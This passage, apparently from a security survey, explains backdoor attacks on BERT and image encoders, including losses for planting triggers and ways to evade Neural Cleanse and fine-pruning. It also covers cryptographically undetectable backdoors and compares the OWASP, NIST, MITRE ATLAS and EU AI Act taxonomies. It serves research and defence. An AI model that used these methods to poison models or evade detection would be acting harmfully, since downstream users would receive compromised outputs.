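The attack's success also depended on the user's fine-tuning settings. On sentiment, raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the success rate from 100% to 65%, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.1%. A user could therefore weaken the attack by fine-tuning at nearly the highest rate at which training remains stable. But on toxicity, with the user's own dataset, the attack still worked every time at the higher rate and with smaller batches.

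Triggers can also be real words. When Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, the model classified any negative review that mentioned one as positive. To detect triggers, they proposed inserting each word of the vocabulary into sample texts and looking for rare words that almost always change the model's answer. The triggers stood out clearly in the sentiment and toxicity models, but less clearly in the spam filter. This check tries one word at a time, so it could miss a trigger made of several words.

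### Triggers that need no knowledge of the task

Shen and colleagues removed the attacker's need to know the user's task. They tied each trigger to a fixed output representation instead of a label. If every text containing the trigger gives the marker the same representation, any classifier that uses the marker as its input must produce the same output each time.

To plant the backdoor, they made two copies of BERT, froze one as a reference and trained the other. On clean text, the training error is

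L = Σ MSE(T_i, T′_i)

T_i is the output representation of token i in the model under attack, T′_i is its representation in the reference copy, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them. Keeping this error low preserves the model's normal behaviour. On text with a trigger, the same sum covers every token except the marker. The marker has its own term, MSE(T_marker, V), which pulls its representation towards V, and neither the sum nor this term requires labelled data.

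The attacker can't know in advance which answer V will produce, because that depends on the classifier the user adds. Shen and colleagues therefore planted eight or nine triggers and spread their representations out, so that different triggers would probably give different answers. A linear classifier computes its scores as W·V + B, so replacing V with −V reverses the sign of W·V and leaves the constant B unchanged. The best arrangement put the representations at the corners of a cube, using blocks of 1s and −1s. With this arrangement, eight triggers reached 95% of the classes on average in a four-class news task and 67.8% in a nine-class task about YouTube. Sixteen triggers raised the YouTube figure to 82%. Once the derived model is in service, the attacker tries each trigger and sees which answer it gives.

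Success rates depend heavily on the length of a text, so Shen and colleagues counted how many times they had to insert a trigger to change the answer. They compared their backdoor with Kurita's, which they had trained on short film reviews. Both needed one insertion on those reviews, but on abusive Twitter posts Shen's needed an average of 1.14 and Kurita's 6.27. The comparison favours Shen's method because it tests Kurita's outside the task it was built for, but an attacker who doesn't know the user's task would face the same problem. Long emails were difficult for both, and Shen's backdoor needed five or six insertions in the two spam collections.

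The backdoor also worked when the task was to label every word. In a tool that finds names of people, places and organisations, a trigger reduced accuracy on the names from 98.47% to zero.

Shen and colleagues also tested how long the backdoor lasted. It survived 25 training passes over the same 8,000 reviews. With more reviews, most triggers began to weaken at about 128,000, and none remained effective at 512,000. Once the model has learned the task, repeated passes over a small dataset teach it little, whereas fresh data keeps changing its weights. Most of the text-classification datasets that the team found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples, too few to offer much protection.

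Common words worked as triggers, although Kurita and colleagues had expected fine-tuning to overwrite them. "The" appeared 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data, yet inserting it an average of 1.72 more times was enough to change an answer. Words that mattered to the task were less effective, with "great" needing 8.40 insertions and "bad" 14.8. Fine-tuning on reviews has to adjust how the model treats praise and criticism, but it can leave the treatment of "the" mostly unchanged.

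Shen and colleagues found that the backdoor was in the model's layers, not its embeddings. When they combined a clean model's embeddings with the backdoored model's layers, text containing the trigger still produced the attacker's representation. When they combined the backdoored model's embeddings with the clean model's layers, the result behaved normally. Inspecting only the embeddings of suspicious words would therefore have missed the backdoor.

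The team uploaded a clearly labelled backdoored model to Hugging Face, and the company confirmed that the threat was serious. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later defence that exploits the fixed representation. The similarity between BERT's representations with and without a trigger word was 0.97 in a clean model and 0.08 in a backdoored one, where 1 means the representations point the same way. By searching for words that sharply change the representation, the defence found at least 98.3% of the backdoors planted in 15 language models.

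### BadEncoder and self-supervised image models

Image encoders can also learn from unlabelled data. In one common method, a program crops or blurs each picture in two ways, then trains the encoder to give both versions similar features and to give different pictures dissimilar features. A developer then collects some labelled pictures and trains a small classifier on their features.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, attacked the encoder and left the developer's training alone. Their attacker picks a task and an answer, such as "truck", finds at least one picture of a truck online, and gathers unlabelled pictures of anything at all. Starting from an honest encoder f, the attacker trains a backdoored version f′ to minimise

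L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ = −average of s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r))

L₁ = −average of s(f′(r), f(r))

L₂ = −average of s(f′(x), f(x))

Here x is an unlabelled picture, x ⊕ e is the same picture with the trigger added, and r is the reference picture of a truck. The function s measures how similar two lists of features are, and the minus signs mean that training increases the similarity. L₀ gives triggered pictures the truck's features. L₁ preserves the reference picture's own features, so that the developer's classifier will recognise it as a truck. L₂ preserves the features of ordinary pictures. Without L₀ or L₂, the attack's success rate fell below 10%, and without L₁ it was 59%.

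With a white square as the trigger, the full method succeeded 95.0% to 99.7% of the time on encoders the researchers had trained themselves, and at least 98.9% of the time on a public encoder from Google and 99.3% on CLIP. The accuracy of models built on these encoders usually stayed within one point of normal. Some of the success rates need to be compared with results from a clean encoder. In one test, the attacker's chosen answer was a digit that was also the most common answer, so up to 46% of pictures with the trigger got that answer without any backdoor.

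CLIP can also classify pictures when the developer has no labelled examples. It compares a picture's features with those of phrases such as "A photo of a truck" and picks the closest phrase. The backdoor worked here too, causing CLIP to classify 99.96% of marked pictures as trucks. It lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 94.6% to 92.8%.

The attack's success depended heavily on the reference picture. One truck photograph gave a success rate of 99.73%, but two others gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the derived model did not recognise them as trucks. Using all three gave 99.24%, so several pictures are a safer choice for an attacker who can't test the derived model. The developer in these experiments trained a new classifier on the encoder's features without fine-tuning the encoder, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would survive the kind of retraining that Shen and colleagues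 tested.

### What each attacker needs to know

| Attack | Knowledge of the later task | Data | Choice of answer | What the user retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Type of task and target class | Labelled texts from the same or a similar task | Chosen in advance | All weights |
| Shen and colleagues | None | Unlabelled text | Found by trying triggers on the finished model | All weights |
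| Jia and colleagues | Task and target class | Unlabelled pictures and at least one of the target | Chosen in advance | New classifier only |

Shen's method gives the attacker less control than Kurita's but can affect more downstream models. A criminal trying to get past one company's spam filter might prefer Kurita's method, while someone who poisons a general-purpose model and waits to see who adopts it would prefer Shen's. BadEncoder can target several tasks at once, with a separate trigger for each, but the attacker has to guess the tasks in advance.

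These results may not apply to current language models, which are far larger than the BERT model in the experiments, with its 110 million weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that some attacks that edit weights directly had less effect on modern open models than on earlier ones. They found no steady trend with size, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer.

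### Searching for the trigger

Yao and colleagues had tried Neural Cleanse, among other defences, against their latent backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) observed in *Neural Cleanse* that a backdoor lets an attacker make the model assign any image to the target class by adding a small mark. Without a backdoor, getting the model to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign should take a much larger change. The defender can therefore look for a class that is suspiciously easy to reach, a method known as trigger inversion.

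For each class t, the defender takes some clean images and searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets where the pattern goes, that minimise

ℓ(t, f((1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ)) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the altered images come out as class t. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it favours a small mark. The search produces one candidate trigger per class. The defender then tests whether the smallest candidate is unusually small, using the anomaly index that *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out:

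anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a candidate's size from the median. If the median size is 100 pixels, the MAD is 10 pixels, and the smallest candidate covers 30 pixels, the index is about 4.7. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

The method assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern of pixels and that few classes are targets. Wang, Mei and colleagues showed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that such searches miss triggers that change the style of a whole image. The method can raise false alarms too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that in one model the recovered "trigger" for the class "airplane" looked like an actual airplane, so the model was right to respond to it. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the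 kind of small patch it was designed to find.

Neural Cleanse cannot search an encoder directly because an encoder has no classes, so Jia and colleagues had to apply it to the finished classifiers. For three of them, the index was between 1.25 and 1.94, below the threshold. Text is also harder to search, because a program can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word. Neural Cleanse remains a common test for new attacks, including the dormant backdoor in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026).

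### Removing inactive neurons

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their traffic-sign network that activated only when the sticker was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a defense on this observation in *Fine-Pruning*. They ran clean inputs through a suspect network, recorded each neuron's average activity in the last convolutional layer, and removed neurons one by one, starting with the least active. They stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%.

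The first neurons pruned responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next group responded mainly to the trigger, and removing it disabled the backdoor with little effect on accuracy. Pruning reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector. Success rates fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, so these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

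Pruning fails if the same neurons handle both clean and triggered inputs, and Liu and colleagues built an attack that makes this happen. Their defense, fine-pruning, prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data. Pruning removes the neurons that stay inactive on clean data, which fine-tuning would barely change, and fine-tuning can then change the shared neurons that remain. In the traffic-sign network, fine-pruning cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 29%. In some other tests, the rate fell to 0%, with a 0.4% drop in accuracy.

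The defence was much less useful against Shen's language-model backdoor. Most triggers still worked after Shen and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons, which reduced accuracy from 98.35% to 89.45%. The derived model had already been fine-tuned on clean data, so this result challenges the claim that a backdoor occupies neurons the main task doesn't need.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

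Each defence worked until somebody designed an attack to evade it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether any defence could hold against every attack. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then charges applicants to tell them which small changes to their applications, such as different final digits in the amount requested, will guarantee approval.

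Let h be the model that honest training would produce, which answers either 1 or −1. The dishonest company instead produces a model h̃ and a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application x into a very similar x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program (one whose running time grows only moderately with problem size) can tell h̃ from h. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for testers who can read every weight.

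The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" is that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of cryptography depends on them.

The proof uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret signing key can produce a valid signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The attacker treats part of each input as a message m and another part as a possible signature σ, and adds a signature check to the model:

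h̃(m, σ) = −h(m, σ) if σ is a valid signature of m, and h(m, σ) otherwise

An ordinary input has almost no chance of containing a valid signature, so h̃ is as accurate as h. An efficient tester without the secret key can't find an input on which the two models disagree, because that would require forging a valid signature, which a secure signature scheme prevents. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help, because old signatures don't help anyone forge new ones.

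A tester who can read the model's weights still can't find a triggering input, but might notice the signature check itself. The second theorem deals with such testers, for a much narrower type of model:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) )

The numbers in g_i and b_i are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights w_i. The attacker runs the training honestly on the correct data but tampers with the random numbers. Each g_i looks like an ordinary random draw but is chosen so that adding a secret key to x shifts the value inside each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the cosine's sign. Since every term changes sign, the answer does too. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie post-quantum cryptography. Unlike in the signature version, anyone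 who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

### What the theorem means for trained networks

If their cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a universal detector. They don't show that the backdoors of Gu, Kurita or Shen are undetectable, and several methods detect some of those. The white-box proofs also apply only to networks with one hidden layer of random features, whereas developers normally train all the layers of a much deeper network. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

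"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any network can be rewritten, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it gives exactly the same answers but its gradient is zero for every possible training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning then cannot change its weights, so a signature backdoor inside it stays intact. A developer who tried to adapt such a model would probably notice that the copied layers never learned anything, so the technique is better suited to a model that users run as it is.

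A user can get some protection without detecting an attack by running the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise, and averaging the answers. This cancels the effect of small changes, but the user has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and stronger noise makes the model less accurate. A customer could also demand proof that a supplier ran the agreed training program. The second theorem shows that such a proof must cover the random numbers as well as the data and the code.

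Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors planted only through mislabelled training data can't have this cryptographic protection. To plant one, the attacker trains a model on examples labelled as triggered or not, and the model learns the rule that separates them. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant. The defender still has to obtain those examples, which may be difficult when triggers are rare.

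Kaneko's result gives little reassurance to someone who downloads a base model from an untrusted publisher. Goldwasser's attacker tampers directly with the weights or the random numbers, and the publisher controls both.

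## 2023 to 2026: how security taxonomies define these attacks

Researchers were classifying attacks on machine learning long before developers reused pretrained models on a large scale. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) was written mainly with spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind. It classified attacks by whether the attacker interferes with training or only with the finished system, whether the attacker targets particular inputs or any input, and whether the attack breaks integrity or availability. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the filter, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the filter becomes useless.

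This definition of integrity suits a filter but is too narrow for a model that names faces or writes text. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) treats integrity as control over a model's outputs, so an integrity attack makes the model produce outputs the attacker chooses. That covers both a poisoned base model and a doctored photograph. The taxonomies that security teams use today are more detailed, but they classify many attacks differently and have no category for some.

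### OWASP's entries for transfer learning and outputs

Entry ML07 in OWASP's machine-learning list (2023), "Transfer Learning Attack", covers an attacker who trains a model on one task and then fine-tunes it on another to make it misbehave. The attacker does the fine-tuning in this definition, but OWASP's example is different. In the example, an attacker trains a model on manipulated pictures of faces and transfers what it has learned to a security firm's identity-checking system, which then accepts the attacker as a legitimate user. OWASP does not explain how the transfer happens, but the firm has inherited a model that somebody else corrupted, much like the victims in the experiments of 2017 to 2019.

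The countermeasures for ML07 fit neither version very well. OWASP recommends monitoring training datasets, getting them from trusted sources, separating training and deployment environments, running security audits and using differential privacy. The list doesn't specifically include checking the base model. Differential privacy adds noise so that no single record has much influence on a model. This would limit the influence of the records the developer adds, but a backdoor already in the base model doesn't depend on those records.

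ML09, "Output Integrity Attack", has a similar mismatch between its definition and its example. OWASP defines it as manipulating a model's output "in order to change its behavior" or to harm the system around it. But the example is the hospital where an attacker alters finished diagnoses, which does not change the model's behaviour. The countermeasures also protect answers the model has already produced, so ML09 makes most sense as an entry for output tampering.

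Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) is an early article that resolves the two ambiguities. It describes ML07 as an attacker retraining an existing model on malicious data and getting the altered version into an application, perhaps to evade an intrusion detector. This reading stays close to OWASP's definition. For ML09, it describes an attacker who gains access to a model's output and falsifies it, which is close to OWASP's example.

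### Where the OWASP entries overlap

Suppose an attacker trains a face recogniser on manipulated photographs and uploads it, and a security firm downloads it and adapts it for its own staff. Four OWASP entries describe some part of this attack:

- ML02, "Data Poisoning Attack", covers the manipulated photographs.
- ML10, "Model Poisoning", covers the corrupted weights.
- ML06, "AI Supply Chain Attacks", covers the delivery, because the attacker has modified or replaced a model that the firm's system uses.
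- ML07 covers the firm's adaptation of the corrupted model, if one follows the example and not the definition.

The boundary between ML02 (data poisoning) and ML10 (model poisoning) is especially unclear. OWASP defines model poisoning as manipulating a model's parameters (its weights and constants). In its example, an attacker makes a bank's cheque reader mistake a handwritten 5 for a 2, either by editing the parameters or by altering the training images, which is data poisoning under OWASP's own definition.

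ML08, "Model Skewing", is easier to separate from ML07. The attacker shifts the mix of data that a model learns from, for example by sending false feedback to a lender whose system periodically retrains on it. This attack works through the victim's own update process and needs no base model. ML09 overlaps with ML06 when the tampering comes from software. OWASP notes that a malicious library could modify results, which would count as both a supply-chain attack and an output integrity attack because the library enters through the supply chain and changes the output.

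OWASP also scores each entry from 1 to 5. The words in brackets are OWASP's own.

| Entry | Exploitability | Detectability | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML06 AI Supply Chain Attacks | 5 (easy) | 5 (easy) | 4 (moderate) |
| ML07 Transfer Learning Attack | 5 (easy) | 1 (difficult) | 5 (difficult) |
| ML08 Model Skewing | 5 (easy) | 2 (difficult) | 5 (difficult) |
| ML09 Output Integrity Attack | 5 (easy) | 3 (moderate) | 3 (moderate) |
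| ML10 Model Poisoning | 5 (easy) | 3 (moderate) | 3 (moderate) |

The low detectability score for ML07 is plausible. OWASP explains that a compromised model's results may look correct and as expected, and the backdoored image and language models of 2017 to 2022 did pass ordinary accuracy tests. Other scores are harder to accept. OWASP rates ML07 as easy to exploit, but says in the same chart that it takes a high level of technical expertise. It lists the "Technical" score under "Impact", although for ML07 it explains that score by the skill required, not the damage done. It also rates supply-chain attacks as easy to detect, but warns that they can go unnoticed for a long time. OWASP describes each chart as a sample for one scenario, so adding up the scores is not a sound way to rank the threats.

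The list may never have received the review that would fix these problems. The 2023 version is draft 0.3, and OWASP's page still called it a draft in July 2026. OWASP has been more active with its separate list for applications built on language models, and announced a new edition of that list on 1 September 2026 (OWASP, 2026). FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, nevertheless refers to the draft's ML02, ML06, ML07 and ML09 entries in its AI governance framework, on the page *OWASP ML Security Top 10*.

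### Two terms with several meanings

"Transfer-learning attack" can mean several things. Most commonly, it means that an attacker corrupts a base model and waits for other people to adapt it, as Yao and colleagues did with their latent backdoor. It can also mean an attack through an uncorrupted base model, as when Wang and colleagues altered photographs. These two senses belong together because both kinds of attack reach the derived model through its base model.

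Taken literally, OWASP's definition adds a third meaning, in which the attacker adapts someone else's model. A person who fine-tunes an open chatbot until it stops refusing dangerous requests fits that definition, even though the base model is sound and there may be no unsuspecting developer downstream.

Transfer learning can also be confused with transferability. Security researchers say that an attack "transfers" when an input made to fool one model also fools a different one. The two models need not share weights, and neither has to come from transfer learning. Vassilev and colleagues discuss transferability under evasion, separately from supply-chain attacks.

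"Output integrity" is just as loose. A chest X-ray tool shows how three reasonable meanings come apart:

| What happened | Answer unchanged since the model produced it | Answer free of an attacker's influence | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes "nodule" to "no abnormality" | No | No | No |
| A poisoned model misses the nodule | Yes | No | No |
| A sound model misses the nodule by mistake | Yes | Yes | No |

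ML09 uses the narrowest meaning of "output integrity", that an answer reaches the user unchanged, while the 2016 definition by Papernot and colleagues is about freedom from the attacker's control. A valid digital signature shows only that the answer has not changed since somebody signed it. A hospital that buys a tool with "output integrity" might expect protection from poisoned models, or even a certain level of accuracy, and get neither.

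### NIST: integrity, misuse and the supply chain

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack takes place, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The index at the front arranges attacks mostly by goal and separates predictive AI, such as an image classifier, from generative AI, such as a chatbot.

For predictive AI, the index lists seven kinds of integrity violation: two forms of evasion, four forms of data poisoning, and model poisoning. The data poisoning attacks include backdoors and "clean-label" attacks, which don't need false labels on the training data. The attacks on image classifiers from 2017 to 2019 fit fairly easily into these classes.

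For generative AI, the integrity violations include data poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes a language model ignore its original instructions. The injection is indirect if the model reads the text in a web page or document while working for someone else. The index also lists "misaligned outputs", which describes a kind of result rather than a way of causing it.

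Misuse is a separate goal in this taxonomy. It means getting around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with weapons. An integrity violation harms the people who rely on a system by giving them answers that serve somebody else, whereas misuse gives the person asking the answer they wanted and harms other people. The two can overlap, for example if an attacker removes a chatbot's safeguards and then offers it to the public as the original, so that users receive dangerous advice they did not ask for.

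The index lists only one attack under misuse, prompt injection, although fine-tuning away a model's refusals serves the same goal.

Supply-chain attacks form another top-level group, next to integrity and misuse, although a supply chain is a route into a system rather than an attacker's goal. The group's only attack is model poisoning, which therefore has three identification numbers for predictive AI: NISTAML.011 as an availability violation, .026 as an integrity violation and .051 as a supply-chain attack. For generative AI it has only the supply-chain number, so the index does not show that poisoned weights in a chatbot usually threaten integrity. Data poisoning has the single number .013, whether the attacker wants to break a chatbot or control it. An organisation that logged incidents by number could often tell the goal of a model-poisoning attack, but not of a data-poisoning attack.

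Neither half of the NIST index has a class for output tampering, because Vassilev and colleagues define the field as the study of attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". An intruder who edits a diagnosis in a hospital database exploits a weak password or a missing access control, and could do the same to a diagnosis typed by a doctor. Such intrusions already have names and defences in ordinary cybersecurity. But a security team that uses the index as a checklist could examine every listed attack on its model without checking whether the displayed answer matches the model's output.

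### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems modelled on its widely used catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into a system, staying there or avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 data contains 16 tactics, and a single attack usually involves several.

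The technique closest to model poisoning is "Manipulate AI Model". It covers changes to a model or to the components packaged with it, and MITRE divides it into four sub-techniques:

| Sub-technique | What the attacker changes | Maturity label |
|---|---|---|
| Poison AI Model | The weights, by editing them or interfering with training | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | The layers, or the processing steps before and after them | Demonstrated |
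| Embed Malware | Code inside the model file | Realized |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Chat templates, built-in instructions and similar packaged components | Demonstrated |

Modifying a model's architecture can closely resemble output tampering. An attacker could leave the layers of an X-ray model unchanged and add a final step that replaces "nodule" with "no abnormality". A doctor would see the same false answer as if an intruder had changed it on the network, but the change would happen inside the model's package, so a log of the package's answers would contain the false answer.

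MITRE added the sub-technique for prompt construction on 31 July 2026. According to its description, some file formats store a model's weights and chat template together, and an altered template can also redirect the model's use of other software. In another entry, revised the same day, MITRE makes clear that such an attack needs no software flaw. The program that runs the model works as intended when it processes the template, so a scanner that looks for malware or known flaws may find nothing wrong.

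MITRE's "AI Supply Chain Compromise" describes how a corrupted component reaches its victim. It has separate entries for hardware, software, data, models, container registries (stores of packaged software) and the tools used by AI agents (systems that let a model take actions). MITRE does not use the term "transfer-learning attack", but its entry for models describes the usual setting, in which a victim downloads a model from an outside source and fine-tunes it on a smaller, private dataset. In a related technique, the "rug pull", an attacker publishes a genuine component, waits for people to adopt it, and then releases a malicious update, which a check made only at the first download would miss.

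MITRE also has a technique called "Erode AI Model Integrity", which is much narrower than its name suggests. It refers to feeding a model adversarial inputs that make it perform badly, so that people lose confidence in it over time and waste money fixing it or doing its work by hand. This would include an attacker who kept sending confusing images to an X-ray tool until the hospital stopped using it, but not one who secretly changed a single patient's result, because that attack depends on people continuing to trust the tool. The technique is closer to an attack on availability than on integrity, as most researchers use those terms.

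### What the maturity labels show

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced labels for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means researchers have made it work in an academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked on a realistic system, such as in a red-team exercise, where hired testers play the attacker. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a change to monthly updates and a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by these labels.

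The labels are useful because most published attacks on machine learning come from laboratories, but a technique's label does not always apply to its sub-techniques. In its July 2026 data, MITRE labels "Manipulate AI Model" as "Realized", but the only sub-technique with that label is "Embed Malware", an ordinary software attack hidden in a model file. "Poison AI Model" has the lower label "Demonstrated". The data therefore show real-world use of malicious code in model files but not of poisoned weights.

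Data poisoning can fall under two labels. MITRE labels "Training Data Poisoning" as "Realized", but its definition of "Poison AI Model" also includes training a model on poisoned data. The "Realized" label doesn't show how often an attack happens, since the definition requires only one incident. Some labels also look out of date. MITRE rates phishing with deepfakes as only "Feasible", although the same entry cites real frauds, including one that reportedly cost an engineering firm $25 million.

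### The AI Exchange and the EU AI Act

OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project from OWASP's machine-learning list, groups threats by attack surface, the part of a system an attacker can reach. Its *Threats through use* includes evasion, which it describes as harming the integrity of a model's behaviour. Its *Development-time threats* covers attacks on the engineering environment and the supply chain before a model goes into service. Under this scheme, Wang and colleagues' altered photographs are a threat through use and a poisoned base model is a development-time threat, even if both make a face recogniser return the same wrong name.

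The roadmap in OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* includes feeding the project's work into the EU AI Act and ISO 27090, an international standard on AI security. The NIST taxonomy, by contrast, is voluntary guidance.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is the Act's main rule on these attacks. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against threats specific to AI, including manipulated training data, manipulated pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

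Both main routes to an integrity violation come under this text. The general duty mentions outputs, so it can apply to an intruder who alters a finished answer, even though the list of AI-specific threats omits output tampering. The list does include corrupted base models, which the Act calls "model poisoning". The Act ties the term to pretrained components used in training, whereas OWASP uses it for any manipulation of a model's parameters, and Vassilev and colleagues use it for several goals and routes. A company that used OWASP's definition in a compliance document could therefore describe a different threat from the one in the law.

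The Act as adopted in 2024 applied Article 15 from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The change needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, so providers can confirm the dates in the Act's current consolidated text.

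### Six cases under four schemes

None of these documents classifies all six cases below, so the table applies the documents' definitions to them. The feature-matching input is an altered image like those Wang and colleagues made with an untampered base model. A substituted model is one served in place of the model the customer was promised.

| Case | OWASP's 2023 list | NIST taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS | EU AI Act, Article 15 |
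|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned base model | ML06, ML07 and ML10 | Supply-chain model poisoning; often also an integrity violation | Poison AI Model; AI Supply Chain Compromise | Named as model poisoning |
| Feature-matching input | ML01, Input Manipulation Attack | Evasion, an integrity violation | Craft Adversarial Data; Evade AI Model | Named as an input designed to cause mistakes |
| Safeguards removed by fine-tuning | ML07 by its definition; ML10 | Misuse, though the index lists only prompt injection | LLM Jailbreak | Depends on who does it and where |
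| Altered chat template | ML06 is the closest | No exact class | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | General duty only |
| Answer altered in transit | ML09 | No class | No dedicated technique | General duty, which mentions outputs |
| Substituted model | ML06, if an outsider replaces the model | No class | Masquerading, if an attacker takes over a model's old name | General duty, if an outsider does it |

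The four schemes are most consistent on the feature-matching input, because researchers had studied evasion for years before anyone wrote these lists. MITRE also describes the advantage a public base model gives an attacker. According to its entry on acquiring public components, if those components include parts of the deployed model, an attacker can use them directly to make adversarial inputs.

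The taxonomies disagree about what kind of harm occurs when fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. OWASP defines ML07 by technique, so it covers an attacker who fine-tunes a model. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks first by the attacker's goal, which makes this case misuse. MITRE covers it under "LLM Jailbreak", a technique better known for prompts that trick a chatbot, and the entry explicitly includes fine-tuning, editing the weights and adding adapters. Under the AI Act, a criminal who alters a hospital's model is an unauthorised third party, but someone who downloads an open model and alters a private copy isn't interfering with anyone else's system, so the duty to resist outsiders does not obviously apply.

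The altered chat template is hard to classify because it is distributed with a model but contains no weights. OWASP's supply-chain entry could be read to cover it, since the attacker has modified something that arrives with the model. The index by Vassilev and colleagues lists only model poisoning in its supply-chain group. The template also resembles prompt injection because it adds instructions to the text the model reads, but prompt injection usually comes through the conversation or a document, not the model's packaging.

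Only OWASP has an entry that covers altering a model's answer in transit. The closest ATLAS entry is a sub-technique in which an attacker poisons the software behind one of an AI agent's tools. In MITRE's example, the model correctly asks an email tool to send a message, and the tool sends it but secretly adds another recipient. This is output tampering, though the entry doesn't use that term. The entry covers only tools, so it doesn't apply to a diagnosis altered on its way to a screen.

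Model substitution is the hardest of these attacks to classify, because the supplier may be responsible. If an attacker takes over the abandoned name of a trusted model on a public repository, systems that still request that name will download the attacker's version. MITRE describes this under "Masquerading". But a company that promises one model and serves a cheaper one already controls the service legitimately, so the AI Act's duty to resist unauthorised third parties would not apply, although consumer or contract law might. MITRE lists services that resell access to AI models as infrastructure that attackers use, not as a danger to their own customers.

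### Sorting by goal or by point of attack

Sorting attacks by the attacker's goal helps an organisation see what it could lose. Hospital managers need to know that one attack could expose patients' records and another could change their diagnoses, even if both begin with the same stolen password. Goals also change less than methods. The category of integrity violation is older than chat templates and can cover attacks that use them without being revised, while MITRE had to write a new sub-technique. Sorting by goal also separates people who remove a chatbot's safeguards for private use from those who deceive a chatbot's users.

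Attacks are hard to classify by goal because one method can serve many goals. Prompt injection appears in the NIST index under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. An investigator may also not know the attacker's goal. If a model's weights no longer match the published fingerprint, the investigator knows where the change is, but not whether it leaks data, plants a backdoor or is harmless. The mismatch may not be malicious, as Gu and colleagues found with a popular image model.

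Sorting attacks by point of attack works better for choosing defences, because most checks protect one place. MITRE assigns file fingerprint checks to the stages when developers prepare and build a model, and tests for backdoor triggers to evaluation and later monitoring. Sorting this way also helps show who is responsible. A publisher can sign a model's files, a developer can test the model after adapting it, and a hosting company can protect the answers it sends.

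A single attack can pass through several points. A latent backdoor, for example, involves the publisher's model, the developer's training and the input that carries the trigger, so a taxonomy that lists each attack under one point would leave out two of them. ATLAS avoids this problem by treating an attack as a sequence of techniques, but it then needs several entries for what a victim would regard as one incident. The point of attack is also a poor guide to severity, since an intruder with access to a database of results may only read them or may change them.

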